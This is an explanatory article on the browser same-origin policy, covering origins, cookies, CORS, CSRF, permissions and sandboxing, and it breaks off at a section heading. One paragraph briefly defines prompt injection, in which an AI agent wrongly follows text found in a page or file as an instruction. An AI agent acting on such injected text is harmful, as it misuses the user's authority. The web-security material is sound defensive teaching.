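# The browser's same-origin model: how the web confines untrusted code, and whether AI agents can have an equivalent

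## Untrusted code, the user's authority and the web origin

The same-origin policy is a family of rules by which web browsers stop code from one website from reading or controlling what belongs to another. Browsers need these rules because most web pages contain programs written in JavaScript, the web's programming language, which the browser runs as the page loads without asking the visitor. Anyone who follows a link to an unfamiliar site is therefore running a stranger's program on their own machine. That program can change the page, respond to clicks and typing inside it, and exchange data with the server it came from. It cannot open files on the visitor's disk unless the visitor picks one to upload, and it cannot read mail open in another tab. *Same Origin Policy*, a reference page of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, describes the overall intent as letting people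 visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

A program that the same person starts on a conventional desktop computer can usually do far more. For each file, the operating system keeps a list of the user accounts that may normally read or change it. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog on software design, explains that the system attributes everything an application does to the person who started it, so the application can do anything that person can. A game of Solitaire needs only a window to draw in and a file for saved games, but on such a system it runs with all of the player's authority, so it could delete the player's letters or mail them to somebody. Phones are stricter because their operating systems commonly treat each app as a separate party, and newer desktop systems ask the user for permission before some programs open certain folders.

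### Authority, principals and least privilege

Authority is what a piece of running code can read, change or send. A principal is the party in whose name a system decides what to allow. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder whose vocabulary the field still uses, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence its unit of accountability. By this definition, a principal need not be a person. It can also be a group account that several people share or an app on a phone.

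Desktop systems nevertheless settled on user accounts, and *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives a practical reason. A list attached to a file has to name the parties it admits, and somebody has to keep it up to date. Running programs start and stop constantly, but the people who use a machine rarely change, so administrators can list the people and reason about them. Administrators sometimes create an account for a single program, but every running copy of that program still has the same authority, whatever it is doing.

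Solitaire's power over the player's letters is an example of ambient authority, which code has merely by running in a given place, without anyone granting it for the specific act. Miller and colleagues define it as authority that its user exercises but does not select. When a Unix program opens a file, it supplies the file's name but no credentials, and the request either succeeds or fails. They compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for the right people. The alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. If the player's system had started Solitaire with a ticket for one window, another for one save file, and no other way to reach anything, the letters would have been safe even from a malicious version of the game.

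That arrangement would satisfy the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with, in Saltzer and Schroeder's words, "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle limits the damage that an accident or error can do, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Their example is the military's need-to-know rule. The principle also fits an airline they describe earlier in the survey to show why people who share a system need different authority. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for the flights he handles. The airline might keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. The scheme works because the airline knows in advance what each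 job involves.

### Programs without a fixed job

Many programs have no such job. The task of a general-purpose program depends on the input its user gives it. The clearest example is a shell, which reads commands typed by the user or stored in a file (a script) and carries them out. The interpreter for a language such as Python is another.

Suppose a user runs three scripts in the same shell. One counts the words in a document and needs to read that document. Another copies the whole home folder to a backup server and needs to read everything and use the network. The third deletes photographs more than ten years old. If the shell has one fixed list of privileges, any list shorter than everything the user can do will break some legitimate script, but the full list lets the word counter delete photographs.

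Least privilege is still well defined for a shell, since each run has some smallest set of privileges that would be enough. But nobody can list that set before the script arrives, and sometimes not even then, because a script may read the names of the files it will change from another file partway through its run. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) makes the general point that when designers treat security as a separate concern, it operates without information about what least authority is, because that becomes clear only when a person or another part of the program makes a request. Miller and colleagues conclude that a system should give every running instance its own set of authorities, so that a user can start a program with only the part of the user's authority that the run needs. This makes narrow grants possible, but someone still has to state what each script needs, and the obvious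 person to ask is whoever wrote it, even if that is a stranger.

A browser is in the same position as the shell, but has less information. The next page may hold a newspaper, a game, a video editor or a bank. The page's code arrives just before it runs, its author may be hostile, and hardly any visitor would read a list of requested privileges at every click. The browser sets a script's authority by where its page came from, whether the script draws a clock or moves money. The script can freely use what belongs to its own server's pages but can do very little with what belongs to other servers' pages. A separate barrier, the sandbox, keeps it away from the operating system and the user's files.

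This gives the clock more authority than it needs, so least privilege fails inside the boundary. The authority is also still ambient. Barth (2011) explains in *The Web Origin Concept*, the document that standardized the boundary, that browsers grant authority to content according to its address, regardless of which objects the content can name. In his example, an attacker inserts a script into somebody else's page. The script runs with that page's authority, so it can read the visitor's medical records if the page can. The web reduced the ambient authority from everything the user can reach to whatever one server's pages can reach.

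### The origin: scheme, host and port

Barth's document calls the unit an origin, and treats all addresses with the same origin as one principal. An origin has three parts. The scheme is the protocol at the front of the address, such as http or its encrypted form https. The host is the full name of the server. The port is a number that picks out one service on that server, and addresses usually leave it out. To find the origin of an ordinary web address, the browser

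1. takes the scheme and the host and puts both into lower case;
2. takes the port, or, if the address gives none, fills in the scheme's default, which is 80 for http and 443 for https;
3. discards the rest, including the path to the particular page.

The origin of `https://bank.example/accounts` is (https, bank.example, 443). Two origins are the same only if all three parts are identical. The table has example pairs, several of them from Barth's list. *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter of the textbook for Berkeley's computer security course, CS 161, has similar examples.

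| One address | Another address | Same origin? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| `http://example.com/` | `http://example.com/path/file` | Yes | The path does not count |
| `http://example.com/` | `http://example.com:80/` | Yes | 80 is the default port for http |
| `http://example.com/` | `http://example.com:8080/` | No | Different port |
| `http://example.com/` | `https://example.com/` | No | Different scheme, and so a different default port |
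| `https://example.com/` | `https://example.com:80/` | No | 443 against 80 |
| `http://example.com/` | `http://www.example.com/` | No | Different host |
| `https://example.edu/~ana/` | `https://example.edu/~ben/` | Yes | The path does not count, even if two students wrote the pages |

The origin includes the scheme because otherwise the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site would be one principal. An attacker on a café's wireless network, for instance, could then alter the unencrypted page and use its scripts to read the encrypted one. The full host name matters because the owner of a domain may give parts of it to people who do not trust each other. Barth describes a university whose students publish pages on `example.edu` while its grading system is at `grades.example.edu`. If browsers compared only the last two parts of the name, any student's page could access the grades.

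The origin is too coarse a unit for the same university. All the students share one host, so their pages share one origin, and Ana's scripts can interfere with Ben's pages. Barth concedes that this "might not be desirable" and that the size of the unit is partly a historical artifact. In principle, a browser could treat every address as its own principal and require explicit consent before any two interact. Barth rejects this as cumbersome for developers, because web applications usually consist of many resources that work together.

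Some addresses name no server. A `data:` address contains its whole content, and the browser gives it a fresh, unique identifier in place of a triple, so a `data:` address is not same-origin with itself. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of today's HTML standard, calls such an identifier an opaque origin. A browser can usefully do nothing with an opaque origin except test whether it equals another. For `file:` addresses, which point to documents on the user's own disk, Barth left the choice to each browser. Browsers had historically given local files what he calls "a tremendous amount of privilege", which allowed attacks. He considers a unique identifier for every file the safest option.

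### Sites, users and programs

In everyday speech an origin is a website, but "site" is a separate, looser technical term. When browsers compare sites, they ignore the port and, roughly, check only the part of the host name that somebody can register, such as `example.com`. A webmail service at `https://mail.example.com` and a calendar at `https://calendar.example.com` therefore belong to the same site but have different origins. The browser needs a list of public suffixes, the endings under which unrelated parties can register names. `com` is one, and the HTML standard gives `wildlife.museum` as an example of another. Barth advises against basing isolation on such lists because they are hard to keep current and differ between implementations. Many Japanese municipalities, for example, run public registries quite deep in the naming hierarchy. WHATWG also recommends that specifications compare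 origins rather than sites wherever they can.

An origin is also different from a user. Two customers of the same bank load pages with the same origin, and the bank's server tells the customers apart by their logins. Conversely, one customer with ten unrelated sites open has ten principals active in a single browser, though the desktop operating system would by default attribute all their actions to one user.

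An origin also doesn't correspond to a program. A page can load a script from another company's server, and according to CS 161, that script runs with the origin of the page that loads it. If a newspaper and a bank both include the same visitor-counting script, the same code has the newspaper's authority in one tab and the bank's in another. "Where the code came from" therefore means where the page came from, and a bank that includes a stranger's script trusts it with everything the bank's own pages can reach.

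### How the rule came about

Netscape brought JavaScript to the web in Navigator 2, whose first test version appeared in September 1995. The same release introduced frames, which show several documents, possibly from different servers, in one window, so a script in one document could read another. From version 2.02 on, Navigator stopped scripts on one server from reading the properties of documents on another. Navigator 3, in 1996, let cooperating pages on different subdomains relax the rule by setting a property named `document.domain`, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer ignored the port when comparing origins. Barth's specification, RFC 6454, came out in December 2011. It describes a model that had "evolved largely organically", defines the origin, and leaves the details of what origins may do to other specifications. The current definition of the origin is in the HTML standard, which WHATWG,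 a group led by browser makers, revises continuously. The standard calls origins the "fundamental currency" of the web's security model, and its editors are slowly removing `document.domain` because it undermines the protection. The W3C's page on the subject begins by warning that there is no single same-origin policy, because the exact rules differ from one browser interface to the next.

### Confinement, which the browser does not attempt

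For half a century, confining a program has had a stricter meaning in computer security than it does when we say that the browser confines web code. It means running the program so that it cannot leak the data it is given. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives data to a service, which is a program written by somebody else. It treats keeping the service away from data it was never given as a largely solved problem. The service may still do its work badly, in which case the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, or it may leak the customer's data to its owner, generally without any sign. Confinement is a constraint that a system places on a particular run of a program, so even a malicious program can be confined.

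Lampson's list of possible leaks shows how much confinement requires. The service can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write it to a file in the owner's directory, or send it in a message to another of the owner's programs. It can encode a few bits in the amount of the bill. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program can read the data bit by bit by timing the system. Lampson calls this last kind of path a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication. Forbidding the service to call any other program would be enough, but he dismisses that rule as "quite impractical". He instead proposes that any program a confined program calls must be either confined or trusted, and that the customer must control what the service puts into channels such as the bill.

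A web page would fail at the start of that list, because it can communicate with its owner's server for as long as it is open. For example, a page might offer to calculate income tax. When the visitor types in a salary, the page's code can send it to the owner's server before the visitor presses any button. The code can generally send it to other companies' servers too, because the same-origin rules restrict reading from other origins much more than sending to them. But it cannot look up the salary in the visitor's online banking. The browser limits what a page can learn but does little to stop the page from passing that information on. In Lampson's terms, it provides the access control he took for granted but not the confinement he wanted.

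Some browser makers tried to track where data went. Navigator 3 included an experimental form of taint checking, switched off by default, which let a script try to read data from another domain and then asked the user whether to permit it. Barth writes that taint tracking and the prevention of data leaving the page both "proved difficult to implement at the time". A deeper obstacle was that a strict ban on sending anything to other origins would, according to the W3C's page, also forbid links between them, so each site could link only to itself.

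### Programs that act for one user everywhere

The browser's same-origin model assumes that a piece of code belongs to one server and has little need to deal with others. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading content and taking actions for a user, such as clicking or calling other software. A single task can involve three origins, as when an agent takes trip dates from its user's webmail, buys a ticket on an airline's site and enters the trip in a work calendar. The access an agent needs depends on the request, as a shell's does. Strangers may have written some of the text it reads, which exposes it to prompt injection, where an agent wrongly follows text in a page, message or file as an instruction. *Authentication Is Largely Solved Authorization Isn't* (2026), an essay on access control, argues that the question of what such a program may do, and on whose authority,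 has moved from the background to become "the whole game".

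## What an origin lets code do

The phrase "same-origin policy" covers several rules, and the one that applies depends on what a page is trying to do. A page may send requests to other origins and embed their images, scripts and whole pages, but in general it may not read their data. Cookies, the short strings a server uses to recognize a returning visitor, follow an older rule with a different boundary. An origin gets some powers, such as using the camera, only if the visitor agrees.

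### Inside one origin

Pages with the same origin can do almost anything to each other. WHATWG's standard assumes they trust each other and have the same authority. A script in one page can rewrite another's text or read a password as a user types it there. The pages also share the data the origin keeps in the browser, including `localStorage`, a store that lasts between visits. Any of them can install a service worker, a background script that can answer the origin's later requests in place of the server.

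Not every file from an origin has this authority. Barth distinguishes active content, such as a web page with its scripts, from passive content, such as an image, which has none. The browser tells them apart by the media type, a label that the server sends with each file. A photo site can therefore accept pictures from strangers fairly safely if it labels them `image/png`, but if it labels them `text/html`, an upload could contain a script that runs with the whole site's authority. Some browsers have weakened this protection by guessing a file's type from its content, to help servers that send wrong labels. A wrong guess could make the browser treat a supposed picture as a page.

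Pages that share an origin effectively share its authority. Suppose a shop wants its video-support page, but not its product pages, to use the camera. A script on a product page can load the support page in a frame and insert its own code there, because the two pages share an origin. Barth concludes that browsers should grant or withhold a privilege for the origin as a whole. A site can still give some content less authority than its own. If it puts a stranger's document in a frame with the `sandbox` attribute, the browser by default assigns that document an opaque origin, which cuts it off from the site's cookies and `localStorage`.

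### Reading, sending and embedding

Suppose a user logs in to `https://bank.example` and then opens a page on `https://evil.example` in another tab. The table shows what that page's code can attempt and what happens if the bank has taken no special measures.

| Attempt by the page on evil.example | Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bank page in the other tab | Fails | Only code of the same origin may use a page's contents |
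| Show the bank page in a frame | Works, but the code cannot read or alter what the frame shows | Embedding is open to other origins, and a frame keeps the origin of its own address |
| Submit a form to the bank | The browser sends it, but the code cannot read the response | Sending to other origins is allowed |
| Load one of the bank's scripts | The script runs as part of the evil.example page | A script takes the origin of the page that includes it |
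| Read account data from the bank's API, the addresses where its server returns data to programs | The browser sends a plain request but withholds the response | Reading across origins needs the other server's consent |
| Read the bank's `localStorage` | Fails | Stored data belongs to the origin that saved it |

The first attempt usually fails before any rule about contents applies, because a page cannot refer to a tab it did not open. If the page opens the bank in a new window, it gets a reference, but any attempt to examine the bank's page through it raises an error. A few operations still work, and Barth mentions the one that sends a window to a new address. Aboukhadijeh's slides for a Stanford course show the same distinction with a frame. A page may not change the background colour of another origin's page inside a frame, but it may replace that page with a different one.

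The browser also limits what one origin may send to another. Microsoft's *Same Origin Policy Part 2* lists several kinds of "write" to another origin, including following a link, submitting a form, changing a frame's content and passing a message, and notes that the policy permits only some of them. According to the W3C's page, one origin may send another GET requests, which fetch something, and POST requests, which submit something. Unless the receiving server allows it, the origin may not send PUT or DELETE requests, which replace or remove things on a server, or add custom headers, which are extra labelled lines before a request's content.

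Google's developer guide on web.dev calls the permission to embed "mostly a historical artifact". It is the least clear-cut of the permissions, because displaying a resource often reveals something about it. A page that displays another site's image cannot read its pixels but does learn its height and width. Framing also allows clickjacking, in which an attacker places a transparent frame of a bank's page over a harmless-looking button, so that the visitor's click lands on the bank's "confirm" button. The bank can prevent this by sending a `frame-ancestors` rule, which lists the sites that may frame it.

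### Scripts from elsewhere

An included script runs with the page's authority, so Barth interprets including it as a declaration that the page trusts whatever comes from that address. By the same rule, if `evil.example` loads a bank's script, the script runs as `evil.example` and can't reach the bank's pages.

A script included from another origin can, however, expose data to the page that includes it. Suppose the bank's server generates a script for each customer that sets a variable to the account balance. The page on `evil.example` can include that script, the browser may attach the customer's cookie to the request, and the attacker's code can then read the variable. The W3C's page therefore warns sites not to rely on the same-origin policy to protect secrets in any format that happens to parse as script.

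Developers once used this gap on purpose. Educated Guesswork's *Understanding The Web Security Model, Part IV* gives the example of a weather service that other sites use on their pages. Ordinary code on those pages cannot read the service's responses. So the page defines a function that accepts a temperature, then loads a script from the service that calls the function with the temperature. Developers called this technique JSONP, and Google, Twitter and LinkedIn all offered interfaces that used it. But to get a single number, the page had to let the weather service run any code there, including code that stole the page's cookies.

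### Cookies have their own boundary

A server sets a cookie by sending a name and a value, such as a session identifier for a logged-in customer. The browser stores the cookie and returns it with later requests to that server. The server uses it to recognize the customer, because the web's basic protocol does not connect one request with the next.

Cookies predate the current definition of an origin, and their scope does not match it. Bingler, West and Wilander (2025) acknowledge in *Cookies*, a draft revision of the cookie standard, that browsers send a host's cookies to every port on that host, although the same-origin policy separates the ports. A server can also extend a cookie's scope to other hosts. If `mail.example.com` sets a cookie with `Domain=example.com`, the browser will also send it to `calendar.example.com` and every other subdomain, though each is a separate origin. Within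 a cookie's scope, the `Secure` attribute restricts it to encrypted connections and `HttpOnly` hides it from scripts.

A page on `evil.example` cannot read the bank's cookies under either scheme. The mismatch matters between neighbouring sites, such as two university departments that run servers on different ports of one machine. The origin keeps their pages apart, but each department's server receives the other's cookies and can use them to impersonate visitors. The cookie rules are still being revised. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, approved the text by Bingler and colleagues as a proposed standard (*Protocol Action*), and van Kesteren and Hofmann (2026) have already drafted a replacement, *Cookies*.

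### Crossing by consent: cross-origin resource sharing

Sites that want to let others read their data can use cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), a set of headers that specify which other origins the browser should allow to read a response. According to MDN's reference for web developers, *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)*, the feature has been available across browsers since July 2015.

In the simplest case, which takes one request and one response, a script on `trips.example` requests the public timetable of `airline.example`. The browser sends the request with an `Origin` header naming `https://trips.example`, which the script can't alter. To let the script read the timetable, the airline's server returns it with an `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header set either to that origin or to `*`, which allows any origin. If the header is missing or names a different origin, the browser still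 receives the timetable but tells the script only that an error occurred.

Withholding the response would be no help if the request itself did the damage, for instance by deleting an entry in a calendar. For requests that an old-fashioned web form could not have produced, the browser therefore makes an advance check called a preflight. Suppose the script on `trips.example` wants to add a flight to the visitor's calendar at `calendar.example`, using the visitor's login there:

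1. The script asks the browser to send a POST request whose content type is JSON, a common format for structured data, and to include credentials such as cookies. Forms cannot send JSON, so the browser holds the request back.
2. The browser sends `calendar.example` a preflight, which uses the OPTIONS method and so should change nothing on the server. It names the origin `https://trips.example`, the method POST and the content-type header that the real request will carry. It contains no cookies.
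3. The calendar's server responds with the origin, methods and headers that it accepts, and with `Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true`. It may add a period, such as 86,400 seconds, for which the browser can remember the result.
4. If the response covers the planned request, the browser sends it, with the calendar's cookies unless a cookie rule prevents that. If it does not, the browser never sends the request.
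5. The calendar's server adds the entry and again returns headers that admit `https://trips.example`. The browser then lets the script read the result.

Cross-origin requests that carry credentials, such as cookies, have stricter rules. The script must explicitly ask for credentials to be included, and to share the response, the server must name the one origin it allows, because browsers do not accept `*` for these requests. If they did, an administrator who set `*` by mistake could let any website read customers' private data.

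Educated Guesswork traces the list of requests that skip the preflight to what forms could already do, which is why a POST can skip it even though it can do as much harm as a PUT. Any page could already submit a form to another site's server, so server operators had to defend against such requests, and CORS gave attackers nothing new by letting scripts send them too. Anything beyond what forms could do requires the server's agreement. An old server whose operator has never heard of CORS sends none of the new headers, so the browser treats it as it did before.

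Educated Guesswork argues that stripping out cookies would not make it safe to let scripts read everything, because cookies are not the browser's only ambient authority. A computer inside a company can reach servers behind the company's firewall, some of which show their contents to anyone who can connect. A script from outside, running on that computer, could read those contents without any cookie.

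In CORS, the server's operator gives consent, and the browser does not ask the visitor. That consent covers an entire origin. Once the calendar allows `https://trips.example`, every script on every page of that origin can do whatever the calendar permits, whether or not the visitor has asked for a booking. A well-designed calendar service would ask the visitor first and keep a list of approved sites for each account, but CORS does not require this.

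### Passing messages between windows

CORS connects a page with a server, while `postMessage` lets two pages open in the same browser communicate. WHATWG recommends it in place of the older `document.domain` setting. Airline sites often use `postMessage` with a payment company's form. The airline's page embeds the form in a frame from `pay.example`, and the customer types the card number there, where the airline's scripts cannot read it. When the payment succeeds, the frame's code calls `postMessage` on the airline's window, passing a short message, such as a receipt number, and the origin it expects that window to have.

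The browser checks the expected origin before it delivers anything, because somebody may have navigated the window elsewhere in the meantime. It then gives the airline's page only the message and the sender's true origin. The airline's code can ignore the message or act on it, and it should compare the sender's origin with `https://pay.example` before it issues a ticket. The browser does not make that comparison, so if the developer forgets it, any page that holds a reference to the window can send a fake receipt.

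### The browser as a confused deputy

A hostile page can use a visitor's login at another site without seeing it, because the browser lets one site send requests to another and attaches cookies according to where each request is going. This attack is called cross-site request forgery, or CSRF. For example, a customer logs in to `bank.example` and receives a session cookie. Without logging out, she visits `evil.example`, where a hidden form contains the address of the bank's transfer page, the attacker's account number and an amount. A script submits the form, and the browser attaches the bank's cookie because the request is going to the bank. The bank's server receives a valid session cookie and a well-formed instruction, so it makes the transfer. The attacker cannot read the confirmation page, but the transfer still goes through.

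*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the general form of this mistake through an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The operators let the compiler, a program that translates other programs, write files in a system directory, where it kept statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

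Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could reject output file names in that directory, but someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more. The code that wrote the output was originally correct, and became wrong only when the operators added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. The company added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers that the user give the compiler a capability, which both identifies the output file and permits writing to it. A user without a capability for the billing file then cannot make the compiler write there.

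In a forged request, the browser has the same role as the compiler. The page on `evil.example` supplies the address, as the user supplied the file name, and the customer's cookie supplies the authority. The browser sends the cookie with every request to the bank, whichever page caused it, so the bank cannot tell from the cookie alone whether its customer or a stranger chose the payee.

*Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) estimates that a cross-site request forgery (CSRF) attack costs $10 to mount, enough for a domain name, a certificate and a server. In the best-known case it describes, an attacker used a Gmail vulnerability to add a filter that forwarded all of one man's mail, but according to a footnote, the man later repudiated the incident. The paper also describes login CSRF, in which the attacker's page logs the visitor in to an honest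 site under the attacker's own account. If the site is a search engine, the visitor's searches are then saved in a history that the attacker can read. On PayPal, a victim could enrol a credit card in a dishonest merchant's account, believing the account was her own.

### Tokens and SameSite cookies

The most widely used defence is a secret token. The bank's server puts an unpredictable value into each form it serves and rejects any submission that lacks the right value. The page on `evil.example` can send a form, but the same-origin policy stops it from reading the bank's pages, so it can't obtain the value. The token also makes the request more like Hardy's capability, because the request now works only for a page that received the token from the bank.

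Barth and colleagues compare several designs for tokens. Reusing the session identifier as the token is simple, but a customer who saves a page and emails it to someone also sends the identifier, which lets the recipient use her login. Storing a separate random value for each session avoids that, but the server must keep a large table. A third option is to compute the token from the session identifier with a secret key, so that any of the site's servers can check it and nobody can work out the identifier from it. Developers often forget to protect the login form, because there is no session to tie a token to before login. *Where We Stand (or Fall)*, an analysis of the defences built into web frameworks, found 17 directly exploitable flaws. Nearly all the defences it examined reuse a token across many requests, so a leaked token remains useful to an attacker.

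A server could instead check which site a request came from. For a long time it could tell only from the `Referer` header, which contains the address of the previous page, and many networks removed that header for privacy. Barth and colleagues placed advertisements that caused 283,945 browsers to contact their servers. They found that networks often removed the header on unencrypted connections but rarely on encrypted ones, where a server could have rejected every request without a valid header and still worked for 99.9% of observed users. Barth and colleagues proposed a shorter header with only the scheme, host and port, and browsers now send this `Origin` header.

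With the SameSite attribute, the browser itself provides the defence by limiting when it attaches a cookie. Under `SameSite=Strict`, it leaves the cookie out of any request that another site caused. Under `Lax`, it still sends the cookie when the visitor follows an ordinary link, so a customer who follows a link to the bank still appears logged in. Under `None`, it sends the cookie regardless. Steven Bingler, an editor of the cookie draft, gives a contrived example in which a site tricks a visitor into clicking a button in a hidden frame that deletes all her files at a cloud storage service. Under `Strict` or `Lax`, the frame gets no cookie, so the click doesn't delete her files.

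SameSite compares sites, which are larger than origins, so it does not protect `bank.example` from a compromised `blog.bank.example`. Browser makers tried to make `Lax` the default for cookies with no SameSite value. Valsorda (2025), in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, says this has "mostly failed" because it broke too many sites, especially those where people log in through another company. Some browsers settled on a weaker default that still sends cookies with forged POST requests, and others have sent them for the first two minutes after a server sets the cookie. He considers neither default an effective defence.

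In a newer method, the browser sends a header, `Sec-Fetch-Site`, that classifies each request as coming from the same origin, the same site, another site or no site at all, as when somebody types the address. Go (2025), the source code of the Go programming language's web library, includes a check that uses the header to reject cross-origin requests that might change something. According to its comments, all browsers have supplied the header since 2023. Willison (2026), in *datasette PR #2689*, describes replacing the tokens in his own data-publishing program with the same kind of check, because putting hidden values in every form was "something of a pain". According to *A modern approach to preventing CSRF in Go*, browsers send the header only to sites they consider trustworthy, which in practice means encrypted ones. When the header is missing, Go's library compares host names without the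 scheme, so it can mistake the unencrypted version of a site for the encrypted one.

### Powers that the visitor grants

The camera belongs to no origin, so these rules don't let a page turn it on. For the camera, the microphone, the visitor's location and notifications (messages a site can show even when its page is closed), the browser asks the visitor and records the decision for the origin. If the visitor lets a video-calling site use the microphone, any page of that origin can use it, often on later visits too. A frame from another origin inside the page does not get the permission unless the outer page passes it on.

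Other powers depend on user activation, meaning a recent click or key press on the page. Browsers require it before a page may open a pop-up window or fill the screen, and it expires after a few seconds at most. WHATWG's standard applies the same test to some sandboxed frames, which may send the whole tab to a new address only if the visitor has just interacted with them. The test is simple and never interrupts the visitor. However, activation shows only that somebody pressed something on the page, not that they wanted what followed, and where an agent does the clicking, it is no longer safe to assume that a person was responsible.

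The file picker avoids much of this trouble. When a visitor presses "attach" in webmail, the browser opens its own window listing the files on the disk. The page cannot see the list. The visitor chooses a document, and the page receives only that document's name and contents. No separate permission prompt is needed, because choosing the file grants permission to read it. This is an everyday form of Hardy's solution, in which one act identifies an object and authorizes its use. The visitor only has to know which document to send, without understanding permissions.

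Prompts work less well. *"Shhh...be quiet!"* (Bilogrevic et al., 2021), a study of Chrome users, found that notification requests made up 74% of all permission prompts, and that users granted 10% of these requests on desktop and 21% on Android. Mozilla reported in 2019 that users of a test version of Firefox had accepted fewer than 3% of some 18 million notification prompts in a month, while the acceptance rate for camera and microphone requests was about 85%. Timing probably explains much of the gap. A site usually asks for the camera after the visitor presses a button to join a call, but many sites asked to send notifications as soon as the page opened. Chrome began to show quieter notification prompts in 2020, and Firefox now ignores notification requests until the visitor has interacted with the page.

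These figures measure what people chose, not whether they understood the choice. The best-known evidence on understanding comes from phones. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app listed at installation, and that only 3% of online survey respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Browser prompts are shorter and appear at the moment of use, so people probably notice and understand them better, but the 85% who accept a camera request may include many who would accept it on any site.

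### The local network, signed apps and USB devices

A public web page can also send requests to devices on the visitor's own network, such as a router or printer, and those devices may trust any request that comes from inside. Barth and colleagues had already listed this as a form of CSRF in 2008. Google first planned to have Chrome send a special preflight request that the device would have to approve, but this depended on manufacturers updating millions of routers and printers, and Google put the plan on hold. Since version 142, released in October 2025, Chrome instead asks the visitor for permission before a public site may contact devices on the local network or programs on the visitor's own computer. This request is harder to judge than the one for the camera, because few people know what their local network contains or why a shopping site would need to reach it.

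Google has created a different kind of origin for web apps that need still greater powers. The developer of an Isolated Web App packages it and signs it with a cryptographic key, so a server doesn't send its pages afresh at each visit. The app's origin is derived from the developer's public key. Barth noted in 2011 that browser extensions named in this way are safe from attacks on the system that translates host names into server addresses. In return for the tighter packaging, an Isolated Web App can open raw network connections, which ordinary pages cannot. An attacker who breaks into an ordinary site's server gains all the permissions that visitors gave to its origin, but breaking into the server that distributes an Isolated Web App does not give the attacker the developer's key. Google first offered these apps to organizations that manage their employees' ChromeOS computers, where an administrator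 decides which ones to install.

Browser makers disagree most openly about giving pages access to hardware. Chrome has supported WebUSB, which lets a page communicate directly with a USB device, since 2017. The design copies the file picker. A page can request a device only after a click, Chrome then lists matching devices, and the page's origin gets access to the one the visitor chooses. Mozilla rejected WebUSB, arguing that many USB devices were never built to withstand hostile commands and that no prompt could explain the risk well enough for consent to mean much. In 2020, Apple declined to add WebUSB and 15 other interfaces to Safari because sites could use them to identify and track people. Two security researchers supported Mozilla's argument in 2018 by showing that a page with WebUSB access to certain YubiKeys, small devices that prove their owner's identity at login, could bypass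 the keys' protection against fake login pages. Google then blocked that route in Chrome.

Most people know what is in a letter they attach, but the owner of a security key has no reason to know which commands it accepts. Supporters of WebUSB reply that people would usually install the manufacturer's program instead, which on a conventional desktop system can reach the device and every file the user can reach. The web page is clearly safer for someone who would have installed that program anyway. This argument doesn't apply to someone who would never have installed a stranger's software but can be persuaded to grant a web page access with two clicks.

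## How browsers enforce the boundary

Browsers confine hostile pages with two barriers. The sandbox separates web code from the user's files, other programs and the operating system, and the origin checks separate one site from another. *Site Isolation*, a page in the documentation of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, describes the sandbox as protecting files and devices, and the separation of sites as protecting other websites. A page that gets past only the origin checks can read the visitor's bank balance but not the tax return on her disk. A page that escapes the sandbox can usually read both, because the browser keeps her login cookies in files.

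A visitor can also lose money while both barriers work perfectly. In the forged bank transfer, the browser followed its rules when it attached the cookie, so the fault was a gap in the rules. If a programming mistake in the browser lets a page read the bank's account page, the rules are sound but the browser has a bug. Browser makers can usually fix a bug with an update that doesn't affect websites. To close a gap, they have to change what pages may do, and some sites will depend on the old behaviour, as some did when browser makers tried to make `SameSite=Lax` the default.

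### Seeing every access

Saltzer and Schroeder's survey includes the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. A check is of little use if a program can bypass it. An ordinary desktop program can bypass any check in the browser, because the processor runs the program's instructions directly and the program can ask the operating system for a file at any time. These requests, known as system calls, go to the operating system without passing through the browser.

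JavaScript can do arithmetic and work with text and lists, but it has no system calls, so it can't open a file or contact a server by itself. For anything beyond calculation, a script has to call functions that the browser supplies, such as `fetch`, which sends a request. Each call runs the browser's own code, which can compare origins before acting. Browser makers also decide which functions exist, and they give ordinary pages none that can read any file a script names on the user's computer.

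Browser plug-ins such as Flash Player, by contrast, were conventional programs that drew part of a page and could make their own system calls. Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, explain that the first version of Chromium ran plug-ins outside its sandbox with all of the user's privileges, because sandboxing them would have broken existing plug-ins and the sites that used them. A page that exploited a flaw in Flash could therefore install malicious software regardless of the browser's own rules. Browser makers have since dropped plug-ins of this kind.

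Mediation depends on the browser running JavaScript correctly, which is hard to guarantee. For speed, browsers translate scripts into processor instructions while the page runs. They also use millions of lines of code to interpret untrusted text, images and fonts. Much of that code is in C++, a language in which a mistake in handling memory can let a page's data overwrite the program's own. An attacker who finds such a mistake may be able to make the browser run instructions that JavaScript cannot express, including system calls. What those instructions can do depends on the process they run in, which is a running program with its own memory and permissions from the operating system. Since 2008, the main changes in browser design have been about what to put in the same process.

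### One process for everything

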